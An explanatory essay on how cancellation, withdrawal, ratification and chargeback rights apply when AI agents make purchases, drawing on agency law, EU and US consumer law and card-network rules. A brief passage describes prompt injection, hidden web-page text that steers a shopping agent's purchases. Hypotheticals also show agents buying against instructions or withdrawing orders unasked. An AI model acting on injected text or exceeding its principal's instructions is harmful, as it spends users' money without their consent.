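# Undo windows for delegated commitments: cooling-off rights, chargebacks, escrow, delays and provisional approvals when AI agents transact

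## What makes a delegated commitment reversible

An undo window is the period in which somebody can still cancel, hold back or reverse a commitment. Consumer law, card networks, stock exchanges and courts all provide such windows. They matter to delegation because a person who lets a delegate make commitments for her (the principal) will sometimes find that the delegate has made the wrong ones. Delegates used to be employees, brokers and lawyers, but some are now AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that orders, pays or books without a person approving each step. Whether existing windows suit AI agents depends on how those windows work for human delegates, and a hotel booking has most of the relevant parts.

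A manager asks her assistant to book a room at a certain chain's hotel in Los Angeles. The chain has two there, and she means the one downtown. At 3pm on 1 August the assistant books the one by the airport for the night of 5 August and pays with her card. She notices the address in the confirmation email the next morning and tells him to cancel. Senate Bill 644, the California Legislature's *Hotel and private residence rental reservations* (2023), requires hotels and booking sites to allow cancellation without penalty for at least 24 hours after confirmation if the guest booked at least 72 hours before check-in. In a fact sheet that uses the same dates, the California Hotel & Lodging Association (2024) says the guest has until 3pm on 2 August to cancel, and the hotel then has 30 days to refund her in full. Senator Glazer, who wrote the bill, was quoted in the Contra Costa Herald as saying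 that consumers could now "correct mistakes and cancel bookings they hadn't intended to make".

If she had opened the email at dinner time instead, the statutory right would have expired and she would have depended on the hotel's own terms. She would never have had the right if the assistant had booked on 3 August. According to a summary on the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, the law also exempts negotiated rates that the general public cannot get, so an assistant who used the company's corporate rate may have booked a room with no statutory window.

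### When a delegate binds the principal

Why did she owe the hotel anything, though, for a room she never wanted? The answer comes from agency law. In the United States the usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), a digest of the case law that courts often follow. Agency, on its definition, arises when one person agrees that another shall act on her behalf and subject to her control, and the other consents. (That takes an assenting person on each side, so an AI agent fits the definition only by analogy.)

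The assistant had actual authority if he reasonably believed, from what the manager had conveyed to him, that she wanted him to make this booking. "The hotel in Los Angeles" could mean either hotel, so if he reasonably took it to mean the airport one, the booking binds her even if she had the other in mind.

Suppose the manager had said "downtown, not the airport". He would then have no actual authority, but the hotel might still hold her to the booking under apparent authority. According to Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the third party's. The third party's belief must also trace back to something the principal said or did. If the manager has let him book through her company's account for years, that is probably enough, but his own assurance that he has permission is not.

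A delegate's apparent authority can outlast its actual authority. Actual authority ends once the delegate has notice that the principal has revoked it, but apparent authority lasts until the third party can no longer reasonably believe in it. So a principal who tells only the delegate about the revocation may still owe for what it buys. Under a separate rule, estoppel, even someone who never presented the delegate as acting for her can be liable to a third party that relied on the mistaken belief that it was, if she knew of that belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it.

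The manager may still have a claim against the assistant for what the hotel keeps, because he owes her a duty to stay within his actual authority and follow her lawful instructions.

If the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority, the principal can walk away or ratify. Ratification is a principal's later approval of an unauthorised act, which, in the American Law Institute's definition, is then "given effect as if done by an agent acting with actual authority". Unlike a deal with an undo right, the deal is off unless the principal adopts it. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who served as Reporter for the Institute's Restatement of agency law, compares ratification to an option. In *Ratification*, she points out that the principal can watch the market before deciding, while the third party may be passing up other deals in the belief that it already has one. Legal systems differ in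 how much they protect the third party. In Germany it can demand an answer from the principal, and two weeks of silence count as a refusal. In the United States it can withdraw before the principal ratifies. In England it cannot, because a later ratification takes effect retroactively, from before the attempted withdrawal.

A principal can ratify an unauthorised deal only if she knows all the material facts, but she need not do so expressly. Keeping the benefit of the deal can count as ratification, and so can silence, where past dealings would lead the third party to read it as consent. DeMott describes a Colorado case, *Siener v. Zeff*, in which a lawyer settled his client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and absconded. The client recovered $25,000 from the state bar's client protection fund, and the insurer then argued that by taking the money he had ratified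 the settlement. The court held that, without further inquiry into the facts, the client's conduct did not clearly amount to ratification. Still, a principal who learns of an unauthorised purchase and does nothing risks losing her chance to reverse it.

### Withhold, cancel or compensate

There are three ways to keep a commitment reversible. The assistant could have sent the manager a draft booking and waited for her approval, in which case she would have lost a minute to his mistake and the hotel would have lost nothing. He could have booked at once on terms that allowed cancellation, as he did. Or, if the booking had been non-refundable, he could have offset the mistake by negotiating a credit or reselling the room. Software engineers call this a compensating action because it makes up for an earlier action that can't be undone.

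Withholding takes up the principal's attention on every booking, including the correct ones. A right to cancel places almost no burden on her until something goes wrong, and then the hotel bears much of the loss. Compensation usually leaves some loss unrecovered, even if it is only a taxi fare.

People who build AI agents make similar distinctions. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which proposes a system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, sorts their actions into reversible (clearing a draft text field), compensatable (sending a cancellation after a mistaken notice) and irreversible (completing a financial settlement). In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) use five classes, from actions with no effect to actions that nobody can recall or compensate for. They count restoration as true only if the earlier state was fully recorded, the principal can put it back without anyone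 else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The hotel booking fails that test because the hotel has seen the booking and must itself return the money. Practically no transaction with another party is restorable in this sense. At best, it falls into the next class down, where a known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost. An AI agent that treats a refundable purchase like an edit to a private file confuses these two classes.

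Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that AI agents can call through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software. They rated 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable and 115 as irreversible; most of the rest only read information. The protocol has its own labels for tools, such as "read-only" and "destructive", but when the researchers mapped these labels to their classes, no combination matched "compensable". Their ratings are drafts and probably overstate how reversible the tools are. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with an AI's help, he agreed with 75, moved 67 towards the irreversible end and moved six the other way.

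When cancellation and compensation would do little, the remaining option is to withhold the commitment. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), reaches roughly the same conclusion, that executing a trade or sending an external email calls for stricter safeguards than drafting the email.

### Five questions about any undo right

Two undo rights of the same kind can differ greatly in value. The answers to five questions explain most of the difference. For the hotel booking, the questions are as follows.

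- Who may undo it? The guest. The rule gives the hotel no matching right.
- On what ground? She needs none. A change of mind will do as well as a mistake.
- For how long? Twenty-four hours from confirmation, whether or not anybody has noticed the error by then.
- Who bears the loss? The hotel, which has kept a room off the market for up to a day. The 72-hour condition softens this, because a hotel that allows only the required 24 hours gets the room back at least two days before check-in.
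- What happens once a third party has relied on the deal? Here it hardly comes up. Nobody buys a hotel night in order to sell it on the next morning, and the law covers booking sites as well as hotels.

Goods and money do move on, and then a perfectly good right to undo can become worthless between one day and the next.

### Caldwell's Jaguar

The standard illustration is the English Court of Appeal's decision in *Car & Universal Finance Company Ltd v Caldwell* (decided in 1963, but usually cited by the date of its law report, 1965). The case involved no delegate, but the timing of events in it is relevant here.

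On the evening of 12 January 1960, Mr Caldwell sold his Jaguar to a man called Norris for £975. Norris paid £10 in cash and the rest by cheque, and left as security a Hillman that turned out not to be his. When the bank opened at ten the next morning, Caldwell learnt that the cheque was worthless. He went straight to the police, and through them and the Automobile Association did everything he could to find the car. At some point that day, Norris sold it to a dealer, Motobella, which had notice that his title was bad. On 15 January Motobella sold it to G. & C. Finance, which had no such notice. In August the car passed to Car & Universal Finance, which ended up in court against Caldwell.

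Because of the fraud, Norris's title was voidable, meaning he owned the car until Caldwell chose to rescind (unwind the contract so that each side returns what it received). Under the rule now in section 23 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, anyone who bought the car in good faith before Caldwell rescinded would keep it. Caldwell therefore needed to have rescinded before 15 January. A party ordinarily rescinds by telling the other side, but Caldwell could not find Norris.

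The finance company argued that the contract stood because Caldwell had neither communicated with Norris nor recovered the car. Its counsel added that going to the police proved nothing, since Caldwell might have preferred to sue on the cheque if Norris had won the football pools. The judges rejected both points. Norris had deliberately put himself out of reach, so Lord Upjohn held that communication was "a useless formality". Caldwell had therefore rescinded on 13 January, in time by two days. The loss fell on finance companies that had cheated nobody, although Lord Justice Sellers had little sympathy for G. & C., which had apparently never seen the car. He did say that legislation to share such losses between innocent victims might be overdue.

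The case was closer than the two-day gap suggests. Motobella also bought the car on the 13th. If it had bought honestly, the outcome would have depended on the hour of that sale, since Caldwell could not have discovered the fraud before ten o'clock. The exception is also narrow, covering only a rogue who hides. Where the other party can be reached, Sellers thought a court would be unlikely to accept a rescission that nobody had communicated. A merchant who sold an AI agent exactly what it ordered is not a rogue, so a principal who wants to undo that sale needs some other ground.

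### Why correctable errors are tolerable

No delegate understands a principal perfectly. DeMott notes that many agents who exceed their authority are mistaken rather than rogue. A principal who insisted on zero errors would delegate nothing. Most people accept an assistant who sometimes books the wrong hotel because they expect to catch the mistake and fix it while it is still easy to fix. On this view, a delegate's errors need to be mostly correctable, which is a much easier standard to meet than making no errors.

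Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want), makes a similar case for AI systems in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). He describes a human assistant who tries hard to help but may still misunderstand an instruction. If the assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges, he still counts as aligned, because he was trying to get what she wanted. He also has to judge when to withhold a commitment and ask first, weighing how much the choice matters, how sure he is and how annoying the question would be.

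Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, describes AI that helps people notice and correct their mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in effective control. An AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences can still infer that she wants that idea improved and wants the off button to work. He argues that many imperfect starting points therefore lead towards the same acceptable outcome, a "broad basin of attraction", so designers need only get "close enough". He concedes that some kinds of mistake clearly lead to disaster. He also concedes that if a system has to learn to behave this way, the learning can fail, so such behaviour is not adequate protection against unreliability.

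Some of this carries over to purchases, but Christiano is writing about the delegate's disposition, and an assistant who readily accepts correction may still have booked a non-refundable airport hotel room. Correction improves the assistant's next booking, but undoing this one takes a hotel, a bank or a court, each with its own interests. A commenter on Christiano's post raised a related problem, asking why another AI would trust an AI's commitments if humans can override any of them. One reply was that making a binding commitment and fulfilling it are separate problems, so if people can bind themselves by some other mechanism, they can then have a correctable AI carry out the commitment. Even so, every undo right given to the principal makes the delegate's commitments slightly less valuable to the other party.

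The main objection to this argument is practical, since an error can be corrected only if someone notices it, time remains, and the undo works. The manager noticed because she read an email. If an AI agent also handles the inbox, perhaps nobody reads it, and the problem grows with the volume of transactions. How much time remains depends on when the undo window opens. The hotel's opens at confirmation, which is hard on anyone who finds out late. Rescission for misrepresentation can be more lenient. Standing (2015), a note on an English case, reports that a car buyer's delay did not bar him from rescinding when he learnt the car's true age only from documents disclosed in the lawsuit. But the note also lists what can still end the right, including affirmation of the contract and the intervening rights of an innocent third party.

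The evidence on whether AI agents' actions can be undone is not encouraging. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, ranks rollback as the rarest capability it found, with reversal of outside effects such as payments rarer still. Two of the benchmarks it discusses, AppWorld and τ-bench, check whether an agent acted correctly but not whether anyone could trace and undo a wrong action. Waghmare and Sufi tested some undo procedures directly. In one experiment, a tool call had created a database table, and someone else had since added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database to exactly its state before the call, but destroyed the other person's row. A guard that first checked for later changes blocked the deletion, which preserved the row but left the original mistake for a human to sort out.

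## Cooling-off rights: the European 14-day withdrawal and its American counterparts

Consumers in the European Union can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. This right of withdrawal comes from the EU's Consumer Rights Directive of 2011 and is a broad example of a cooling-off right, which gives a buyer a fixed time to back out of a binding contract. The amended text on EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's legal database, applies it to distance contracts (made online, by phone or by post) and off-premises contracts (made at the buyer's front door, for example). Businesses don't have this right, so a company whose AI agent orders forty office chairs by mistake can return them only if the seller's terms allow it.

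### When the fourteen days start and stop

For goods, the 14-day period runs from the day the buyer, or someone the buyer names, takes physical possession. If one order arrives in several parcels, the period runs from delivery of the last one. For regular deliveries, such as a monthly box of coffee, it runs from the first delivery. For services and downloads, it runs from the day of the contract.

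A consumer who orders a lamp on 1 March and receives it on 9 March can withdraw at any time until the end of 23 March, including before the lamp arrives. If she signs up for broadband on 1 March, the period ends on 15 March, whether or not she has used the service. National law can extend the period to 30 days for contracts that result from a trader's uninvited visit to her home.

The seller has to tell her about the right. If it doesn't, the period lasts a further 12 months, which for the lamp means until 23 March of the following year. If the seller sends the information during those 12 months, the period ends 14 days after she receives it.

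To withdraw, she must send the seller an unequivocal statement before the period ends. She can use a standard form but doesn't have to. The withdrawal is still on time if the seller reads the statement after the deadline, but she must be able to prove that she sent it before then.

### Who pays for a change of mind

The seller must refund the buyer within 14 days of hearing that she has withdrawn, including the cost of standard delivery but not the extra cost of express. It can withhold the refund until it receives the goods or proof that she has posted them. She has 14 days to post them and normally pays the postage, unless the seller failed to warn her that she would have to.

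The buyer may unpack the goods and handle them as much as she needs to check what they are like and whether they work. If she handles them more than that, she owes the seller for any lost value. She can try on a jacket at home for free, but she would probably owe money if she wore it to a wedding. The seller can't deduct for lost value if it never told her about the right to withdraw. If she asked for a service to start early, she pays for the part she has used, so ten days of a 30-day contract priced at €60 would cost her €20.

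Many of the exceptions cover things that the seller would struggle to resell, such as made-to-measure goods, food that spoils, and software or hygiene products that the buyer has unsealed. Others protect capacity that a business has reserved for a particular date, such as a hotel room, a hire car or a catered dinner. The manager's night in Los Angeles, which California law let her cancel for a day, would have had no withdrawal window under the European rule. The rule also excludes purchases at public auctions and anything whose price follows a financial market, because a free right to cancel a market-priced purchase would let the buyer wait to see which way the price moved.

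A buyer of a download loses the right to withdraw once the download begins, but only if she expressly agreed to start before the withdrawal period ended and acknowledged that she would lose the right, and the seller then confirmed both. If any of these is missing, she can withdraw and pay nothing for what she has downloaded.

### The withdrawal button

Cancelling an online purchase used to mean finding a form or writing an email. An amending directive now requires online sellers to provide a withdrawal function as well. It has applied since 19 June 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2673* (2023). The text published by the Council of the EU specifies a button labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, which must stay available and prominent for the whole withdrawal period. The buyer gives her name, identifies the contract and says where the seller should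 send its confirmation. She then presses a second button, "confirm withdrawal", and the seller must promptly send a receipt showing the date and time, which largely solves the problem of proving that she withdrew.

The second button is meant to prevent accidental withdrawals. The preamble also allows, but does not require, sellers to offer withdrawal from part of an order. Buyers can still withdraw by email or with the form, as ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* notes.

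### Three business days in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the European 14-day withdrawal right. A contract ordinarily binds both sides as soon as one accepts the other's offer. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Statutes Allowing Consumers "Cooling Off" Periods to Rescind Contracts* (1997) lists only four federal exceptions, two of which are most relevant here.

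One American counterpart is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule, in force since 1974, which gives buyers three business days to cancel most doorstep sales. *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) covers its history. Supporters of the rule worried about salesmen who talked their way into the house and wouldn't leave. Buyers at home couldn't end the pitch by walking out, as they could in a shop, and many bought encyclopedias out of politeness.

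The other is in the Truth in Lending Act of 1968 and applies when a lender takes a security interest in the borrower's main home. It does not cover loans to buy or build the home, but it covers many home-improvement contracts, because state law often gives the contractor a claim on the house automatically. The borrower can cancel until midnight on the third business day after the deal closes or after she receives the required disclosures, whichever is later. If she cancels, the lender loses its claim on the home and must return what she has paid.

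State legislatures have added hundreds of cooling-off statutes for transactions such as gym memberships, dance lessons and telephone sales. But someone in Ohio whose AI agent buys the wrong lamp from a website has no federal cooling-off right. She has the shop's returns policy, which is often generous, but the shop can change it for future orders.

### How often people cancel

Consumers rarely use cooling-off rights, as far as anyone can tell. Jeff Sovern, a law professor then at St. John's University, tried to measure how often they do by asking sellers. In 2010 three research assistants phoned 1,875 businesses that they thought had to offer a cooling-off period, nearly all of them home-improvement contractors. Two hundred agreed to answer questions (175 contractors and 25 gyms). Of these, 155 said they gave customers written notice of the right to cancel, and together they had given at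 least 162,546 such notices.

Thirty-five per cent of those 155 told Sovern that no customer ever cancelled within the three days, and another 29 per cent said fewer than one in a hundred did. Only 3 per cent said at least one in ten did.

This survey has obvious problems. Nearly nine in ten of the businesses gave no interview, and a contractor willing to spend ten minutes helping a researcher is perhaps less likely to pressure customers into buying. Sellers may also have misremembered how many customers backed out, or preferred not to admit it. Lawmakers designed many of the early rules for businesses that sold only door to door, but Sovern couldn't survey these because hardly any were left.

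Older studies also found that buyers rarely cancelled, though. In a 1981 survey of more than 1,400 consumers sponsored by the FTC, no buyer reported using the agency's cooling-off rule to cancel. In a companion survey, executives at direct-selling companies reported that customers cancelled an average of 0.3 per cent of contracts within three days, although about a third of the executives either didn't know of any cancellations or left them to distributors.

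Low cancellation numbers don't prove that the right is useless. Sovern allowed in a 2024 Marketplace interview (*cooling off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind*) that sellers might be offering better deals because buyers can back out. The 1981 consumer survey gives this reading some support, since most of the buyers were very satisfied. But a figure in Sovern's article, from the FTC's hearings in the early 1970s, is harder to explain this way. Michigan already had a cooling-off law, yet of the 68 buyers who had complained to its consumer council about doorstep sales, only seven had asked the seller to cancel in time.

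Timing partly explains why the others didn't cancel. In the 1981 survey, 82 per cent of buyers received their goods after the three days had passed, so they had little to be disappointed with while they could still cancel. The European rule avoids this for goods by starting the withdrawal period at delivery. People also become attached to what they own. Sovern cites an experiment in which researchers handed out mugs and chocolate bars at random, and about nine in ten people refused to swap whichever they had been given. Some buyers also don't know about the right or don't feel entitled to use it. Among sellers who only gave written notice, 53 per cent said nobody ever cancelled, against 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right aloud. One seller explained that bringing it up might "induce a cancellation". The sellers chose whether to mention the right, so the two groups may have differed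 in other ways too.

Research at Deakin University in Australia suggests that being asked again about a purchase matters more than having a right to cancel it. Harrison reports in *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* that people offered a cooling-off period did not change their minds even when they thought the alternative was better. About 30 per cent responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. Asking buyers to opt in again is closer to ratification than to cancellation. American consumer lawyers proposed a similar rule around 1970, under which a doorstep sale would not bind the buyer until she confirmed it in writing.

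### What the buyer learns and what the seller loses

Economists tend to think of withdrawal as an option. The buyer can find out whether she likes the thing before she finally commits to it, and the seller bears the risk that it comes back worth less. *The Right to Withdraw in Contract Law* (Posner and Ben-Shahar, 2010) models this trade-off.

Suppose headphones cost €80 including delivery, the seller can resell them for only €60 once the box has been opened, and return postage is €5. The buyer tries them on and finds that they hurt, so they are worth only €20 to her. If she returns them, she gives up something worth €20 to her and the seller can resell them for €60. After postage, the two of them are €35 better off in total.

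Now suppose the headphones are worth €70 to her. She will still send them back, because the €80 refund less €5 postage leaves her with €75. This return is wasteful because the headphones go from someone who values them at €70 to a market where they are worth €60, and the postage is lost as well. With a full refund, she returns anything worth less than €75 to her, although a return only makes sense below €55. A refund of €60 would fix that, but it would also make her more reluctant to try headphones in the first place.

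Posner and Ben-Shahar conclude that a right to withdraw has a plausible economic basis "at least, as a default rule", which the parties can agree to drop. They note that American shops often offer returns without any law requiring it. The European right goes further than a default rule, because a seller can't offer the headphones for €74 to a buyer who gives up her right to return them. *Sales Talk, Cancellation Terms, and the Role of Consumer Protection* raises the sharper objection that, in its model of buyers who are wary of a seller's advice, a law requiring more generous refunds than sellers already offer would only add to wasteful returns.

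### Forty orders in a minute

Imagine a woman in Dublin asks an AI agent to furnish her new flat and get her moved in by the end of the month. The agent has the wrong floor plan, and in about a minute it places forty orders, each with a different business, mostly for things that won't fit. How much of this can she undo?

| Orders | What the agent bought | Her right to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Lamps, chairs, shelves and other stock goods | 14 days from each delivery |
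| 4 | Made-to-measure blinds | None |
| 3 | Fresh food for the first week | None |
| 2 | A hire van and a hotel room for moving day | None |
| 2 | Room-planning software, downloaded at once | None, if the agent validly gave the consent and acknowledgement |
| 1 | Broadband | 14 days from the order, less payment for any use she requested |

The withdrawal right works fairly well for the stock goods. The period doesn't start until a parcel arrives, and 28 parcels are hard to miss, so there is less risk that nobody notices the agent's mistake in time, which is the usual worry with AI agents. The reason for the right also still applies, because neither she nor the agent can try a chair before ordering it.

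Because the agent split the shopping up, she has a separate return deadline for each of the 28 items, and some may pass while she is still waiting for the shelves that would have shown her that the plan was wrong. If she had bought everything from one shop in a single order, she would have had 14 days after the last parcel arrived to return any of it.

The broadband contract is more worrying because no parcel arrives to alert her, and the 14 days start with an order she may not know about. If the agent also handles her inbox, she could easily find out only from her bank statement a month later.

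For the blinds, the food, the van and the hotel room, she has to rely on the seller's goodwill, a card dispute, or perhaps an argument that the contract was void for mistake. The blinds are the worst case, because the exact measurement, copied from the wrong floor plan, makes them useless to her and also removes her right to return them. An agent should treat orders of this kind as irreversible and ask her before placing them.

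The doorstep rules fit her situation much less well. Lawmakers wrote them on the theory that pressure wears off once the salesman has gone. An AI agent doesn't feel that pressure, but a web page can manipulate it, for instance through prompt injection, where someone hides text in the page that the agent treats as instructions. Waiting three or fourteen days doesn't remove that influence. If the agent reviews the purchase with the hidden text still in its memory, it may well approve it again, so a person or a separate check has to look at the order afresh.

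### Can an agent acknowledge an obligation to pay?

The forty orders may not bind her in the first place. For online orders, the Directive requires the seller to make sure that the consumer "explicitly acknowledges that the order implies an obligation to pay", which is why checkout buttons in Europe carry wording such as "order with obligation to pay". If the seller doesn't comply, the order does not bind the consumer.

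Here, software pressed the button. In *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026), an issue paper published in July by the Brussels think tank CERRE, Christoph Busch, a law professor at the University of Osnabrück, argues that EU consumer law tacitly assumes a human buyer. According to CERRE's summary, whether an agent can give the acknowledgement on the consumer's behalf "remains unresolved". The series had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in how the rules turn out.

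There is a decent case that it can. People have always been able to buy through other people, and she chose to use the agent. The seller also may not be able to tell who clicked, since an agent working in a browser presses the same button she would. On this view, all forty orders bind her, and she has whatever windows the table shows.

The argument against this is that the button exists to make a person stop and realise that she is about to spend money, and an agent that presses it forty times in a minute gives her no such moment. If courts agreed, she would owe nothing on any of the forty orders, including the blinds. That would be a far stronger right than withdrawal, because the Directive sets no 14-day limit on it and lists no exceptions. The software downloads raise the same question, since she keeps her right to withdraw from those unless someone has validly acknowledged its loss.

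Nobody knows which view a court will take. A cautious seller might block agents or insist that a human confirm each purchase. Forty confirmation requests in a minute would bring back the burden that delegating was meant to remove, and the buyer would probably approve most of them without reading them.

### Who may press the withdrawal button?

Suppose the orders do bind her, and she tells the agent to cancel them all. The Directive gives the right to "the consumer" and neither allows nor forbids her to use a representative. Any unequivocal statement is enough, so an email that the agent sends on her instructions ought to count. To use the online function, the agent must enter a name, a contract and an address for the receipt, all of which it has. It can also keep the 29 receipts in order.

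An agent might even be better than its principal at using cooling-off rights, because it needn't worry about offending a salesman and can put every deadline in a calendar. That would remove some of the reasons people so rarely cancel.

It is less clear that an agent should withdraw on its own initiative. Withdrawal is also a commitment, because it ends the contract. If the agent cancels the one bookcase that did fit, the seller has no duty to supply it again at the old price. The confirmation button should catch such mistakes, but an agent that presses the first button by mistake will probably press the second as well. It would be safer for the agent to prepare the withdrawals and for her to approve them, ideally as one list.

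The withdrawal button may also be missing. Busch points out that many consumer rules are written for a person looking at a screen, while agents increasingly deal with sellers through APIs, which let programs exchange data directly. A requirement to display something prominently makes little sense there. He proposes "compliance by protocol", building information duties, consent and redress into the technical standards that agents use to shop. An obvious candidate would be a withdrawal command that every seller's system had to accept.

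### What bulk withdrawal costs sellers

If each of the 28 stock items is like the headphones, every return costs a seller €20 in outward delivery and lost resale value. That comes to €560 for the sellers, plus €140 in postage for her, on goods that cost €2,240. If she catches the mistake within the hour, before anything has shipped, the cost is close to zero. So how early she acts matters more to sellers than when the window closes.

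A seller would hardly mind losing €20 on one returned order, but AI agents could cause many such returns at once. Human buyers mostly make mistakes independently, whereas thousands of agents running on the same model could misread the same product page on the same afternoon. If a shop took 1,000 of those orders and all of them were returned, it would lose €20,000.

More than four-fifths of the sellers who answered Sovern's question about cost said the right to cancel had cost them little or nothing. That is largely because few customers used it. At the 0.3 per cent rate from the 1981 survey, a €20 loss per cancellation adds six cents to the cost of each sale. At 10 per cent it adds €2, and an agent that orders three sizes of everything to keep one would push the rate to two in three. European sellers can't drop the right, so they would have to raise prices for everybody, stop paying for delivery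 where they now do so voluntarily, or turn agents away. American shops could write a stricter returns policy for agents.

These sums may matter fairly soon. CERRE cites estimates that agents could handle between 10 and 20 per cent of e-commerce transactions by 2030.

### The Digital Fairness Act package

The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation directly applicable in every member state, and add new rules, including on manipulative design, influencers and personalised prices. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) noted the day after publication that the Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions, and that the rules would apply only 12 months after entering into force.

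In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser to the campaign group European Digital Rights, wrote that the EU Digital Fairness Act tackles problems including AI agents acting on people's behalf. But in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and two colleagues (2026) left open whether the act can deliver a high level of protection where agents are concerned.

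Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. Busch had complained in July that EU law protects consumers from such designs but gives no equivalent protection to the agents acting for them. A page with hidden instructions for agents deceives no human reader, but it does change what the consumer ends up buying. A court could perhaps treat that as a material distortion of the consumer's economic behaviour, though a seller could dispute it.

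A companion proposal, COM(2026) 1110, covers withdrawal rights and would amend the Consumer Rights Directive itself. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes its changes to that directive as "targeted amendments" that reduce administrative burdens for traders while maintaining consumer protection. If that description is accurate, the 14-day right would survive, although the paperwork around it might change. Busch had asked for a more fundamental change, a clear rule on whether contracts made through AI agents are valid and who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

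## Card chargebacks when an AI agent made the purchase

The woman in Dublin could not withdraw from the contracts for her blinds, hire van or hotel room, so she might try her bank instead. If she paid by card, the bank that issued it can sometimes reverse the payment through a chargeback, which recovers the money from the merchant's side whether or not the merchant agrees. A chargeback can work weeks after the purchase, and on things that no cooling-off rule covers. Unlike a European withdrawal, it needs a ground. Congress chose the main American grounds in the 1970s, long before software could make purchases.

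### A missing suitcase

A woman in Ohio orders a $290 suitcase online without using an AI agent, pays by credit card and never receives it. The charge appears on the statement her bank sends on 5 April, the last day of her monthly billing cycle.

Her rights against the bank come from Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit. Under *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the bank must receive her written notice within 60 days of sending that statement, so by 4 June. She has to identify her account and, as far as she can, the charge and what is wrong with it. She does not have to complain to the merchant first.

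If the notice arrives on 20 April, the bank must acknowledge it within 30 days and resolve it within two complete billing cycles, and no later than 90 days. Only full cycles count, so she should have an answer by 5 July. Until then she can withhold the $290, and the bank can't try to collect it or report her as late. The bank may credit her account provisionally but doesn't have to, since she hasn't paid the disputed amount. If the bank misses the deadline, it generally has to credit her, and it can't reverse a credit on the basis of proof of delivery that turns up in August.

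Meanwhile, the bank tries to recover the $290. It files a dispute through the card network (Visa, say) under one of the network's listed grounds. The dispute goes to the merchant's bank (the acquirer), which normally takes the money from the merchant. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence, here probably a courier's delivery record. Visa's *Dispute Resolution Rules Will Be Expanded for Compelling Evidence for Keyed Transactions* (2019) defines compelling evidence as material meant to prove that the cardholder received the goods or services "or otherwise benefited" from the transaction. If the banks still disagree, they have another exchange, called pre-arbitration, after which the network can decide the case.

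The network sets deadlines for these steps, but the merchant's payment processor often sets shorter ones, according to Chargeflow, which sells dispute services to merchants. Chargeflow gives ten days as an example.

Only the first half of this procedure is law. Regulation Z covers what the issuing bank owes the cardholder, while the network's rules decide which bank pays and, through it, whether the cardholder or the merchant does. Visa describes its rules as governing the participation of its "financial institution clients". The cardholder isn't one, so she probably can't enforce the rules. Her bank may owe her a refund that it can't recover from the merchant, or it may recover money for her when she had no legal claim to it.

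If she had paid by debit card, she would have depended on the network's rules from the start. Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers from bank accounts, covers double charges and unauthorised payments. But a dispute about the goods generally doesn't count as an error under the rule, according to *Credit and Debit Card Issuers' Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*, an article in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook.

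For the errors it does cover, Regulation E is stricter with the bank, because the money has already left the customer's account. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, according to *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025). It can take 45 days, or 90 for a point-of-sale debit purchase, if it first credits the customer provisionally and lets her spend the money. It may hold back up to $50 of the credit if it has reason to believe the transfer was unauthorised. If it then finds no error, it can take the credit back.

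### The $290 ticket

Suppose the same woman has an AI agent. In March she tells it to buy her a refundable ticket to Denver in August for under $300. On the 10th, it buys a non-refundable one for $290 with her credit card details. The airline's page clearly states that the fare is non-refundable, and the airline issues the ticket the agent chose. By the time she notices, any free cancellation period is over.

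She might first report the charge as unauthorised. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* (2014) defines unauthorised use as use by another person who has no "actual, implied, or apparent authority", and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. If the ticket purchase met that definition, her liability could not exceed $50, and the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* sets it at zero when somebody without authority orders online using only the card's details.

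But the ticket purchase fails nearly every part of the definition. It isn't clear that an AI agent is a "person". If it is a tool, like a browser, she used the card herself and the tool worked badly. If the company behind the agent counts as the user, she gave that company her card. Under the CFPB's comments, a cardholder who gives a card to someone such as a family member or coworker is liable when that person exceeds the authority given, unless she has told the bank that the person may no longer use it.

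The comments leave the question of whether authority existed to state law, under which apparent authority may well be enough. The airline received valid card details, which the agent had only because she supplied them, and would have had no reason to be suspicious of a $290 fare. She also has a ticket to Denver, which is a benefit even if it isn't the one she wanted.

Her second option is to call the charge a billing error. The closest of the seven kinds in Regulation Z covers goods or services that the consumer "or the consumer's designee" did not accept, or that did not arrive as agreed. The CFPB's examples include the wrong item, the wrong quantity and the wrong address. But the airline supplied the non-refundable ticket it had agreed to supply, and if the agent was her designee, the agent accepted it.

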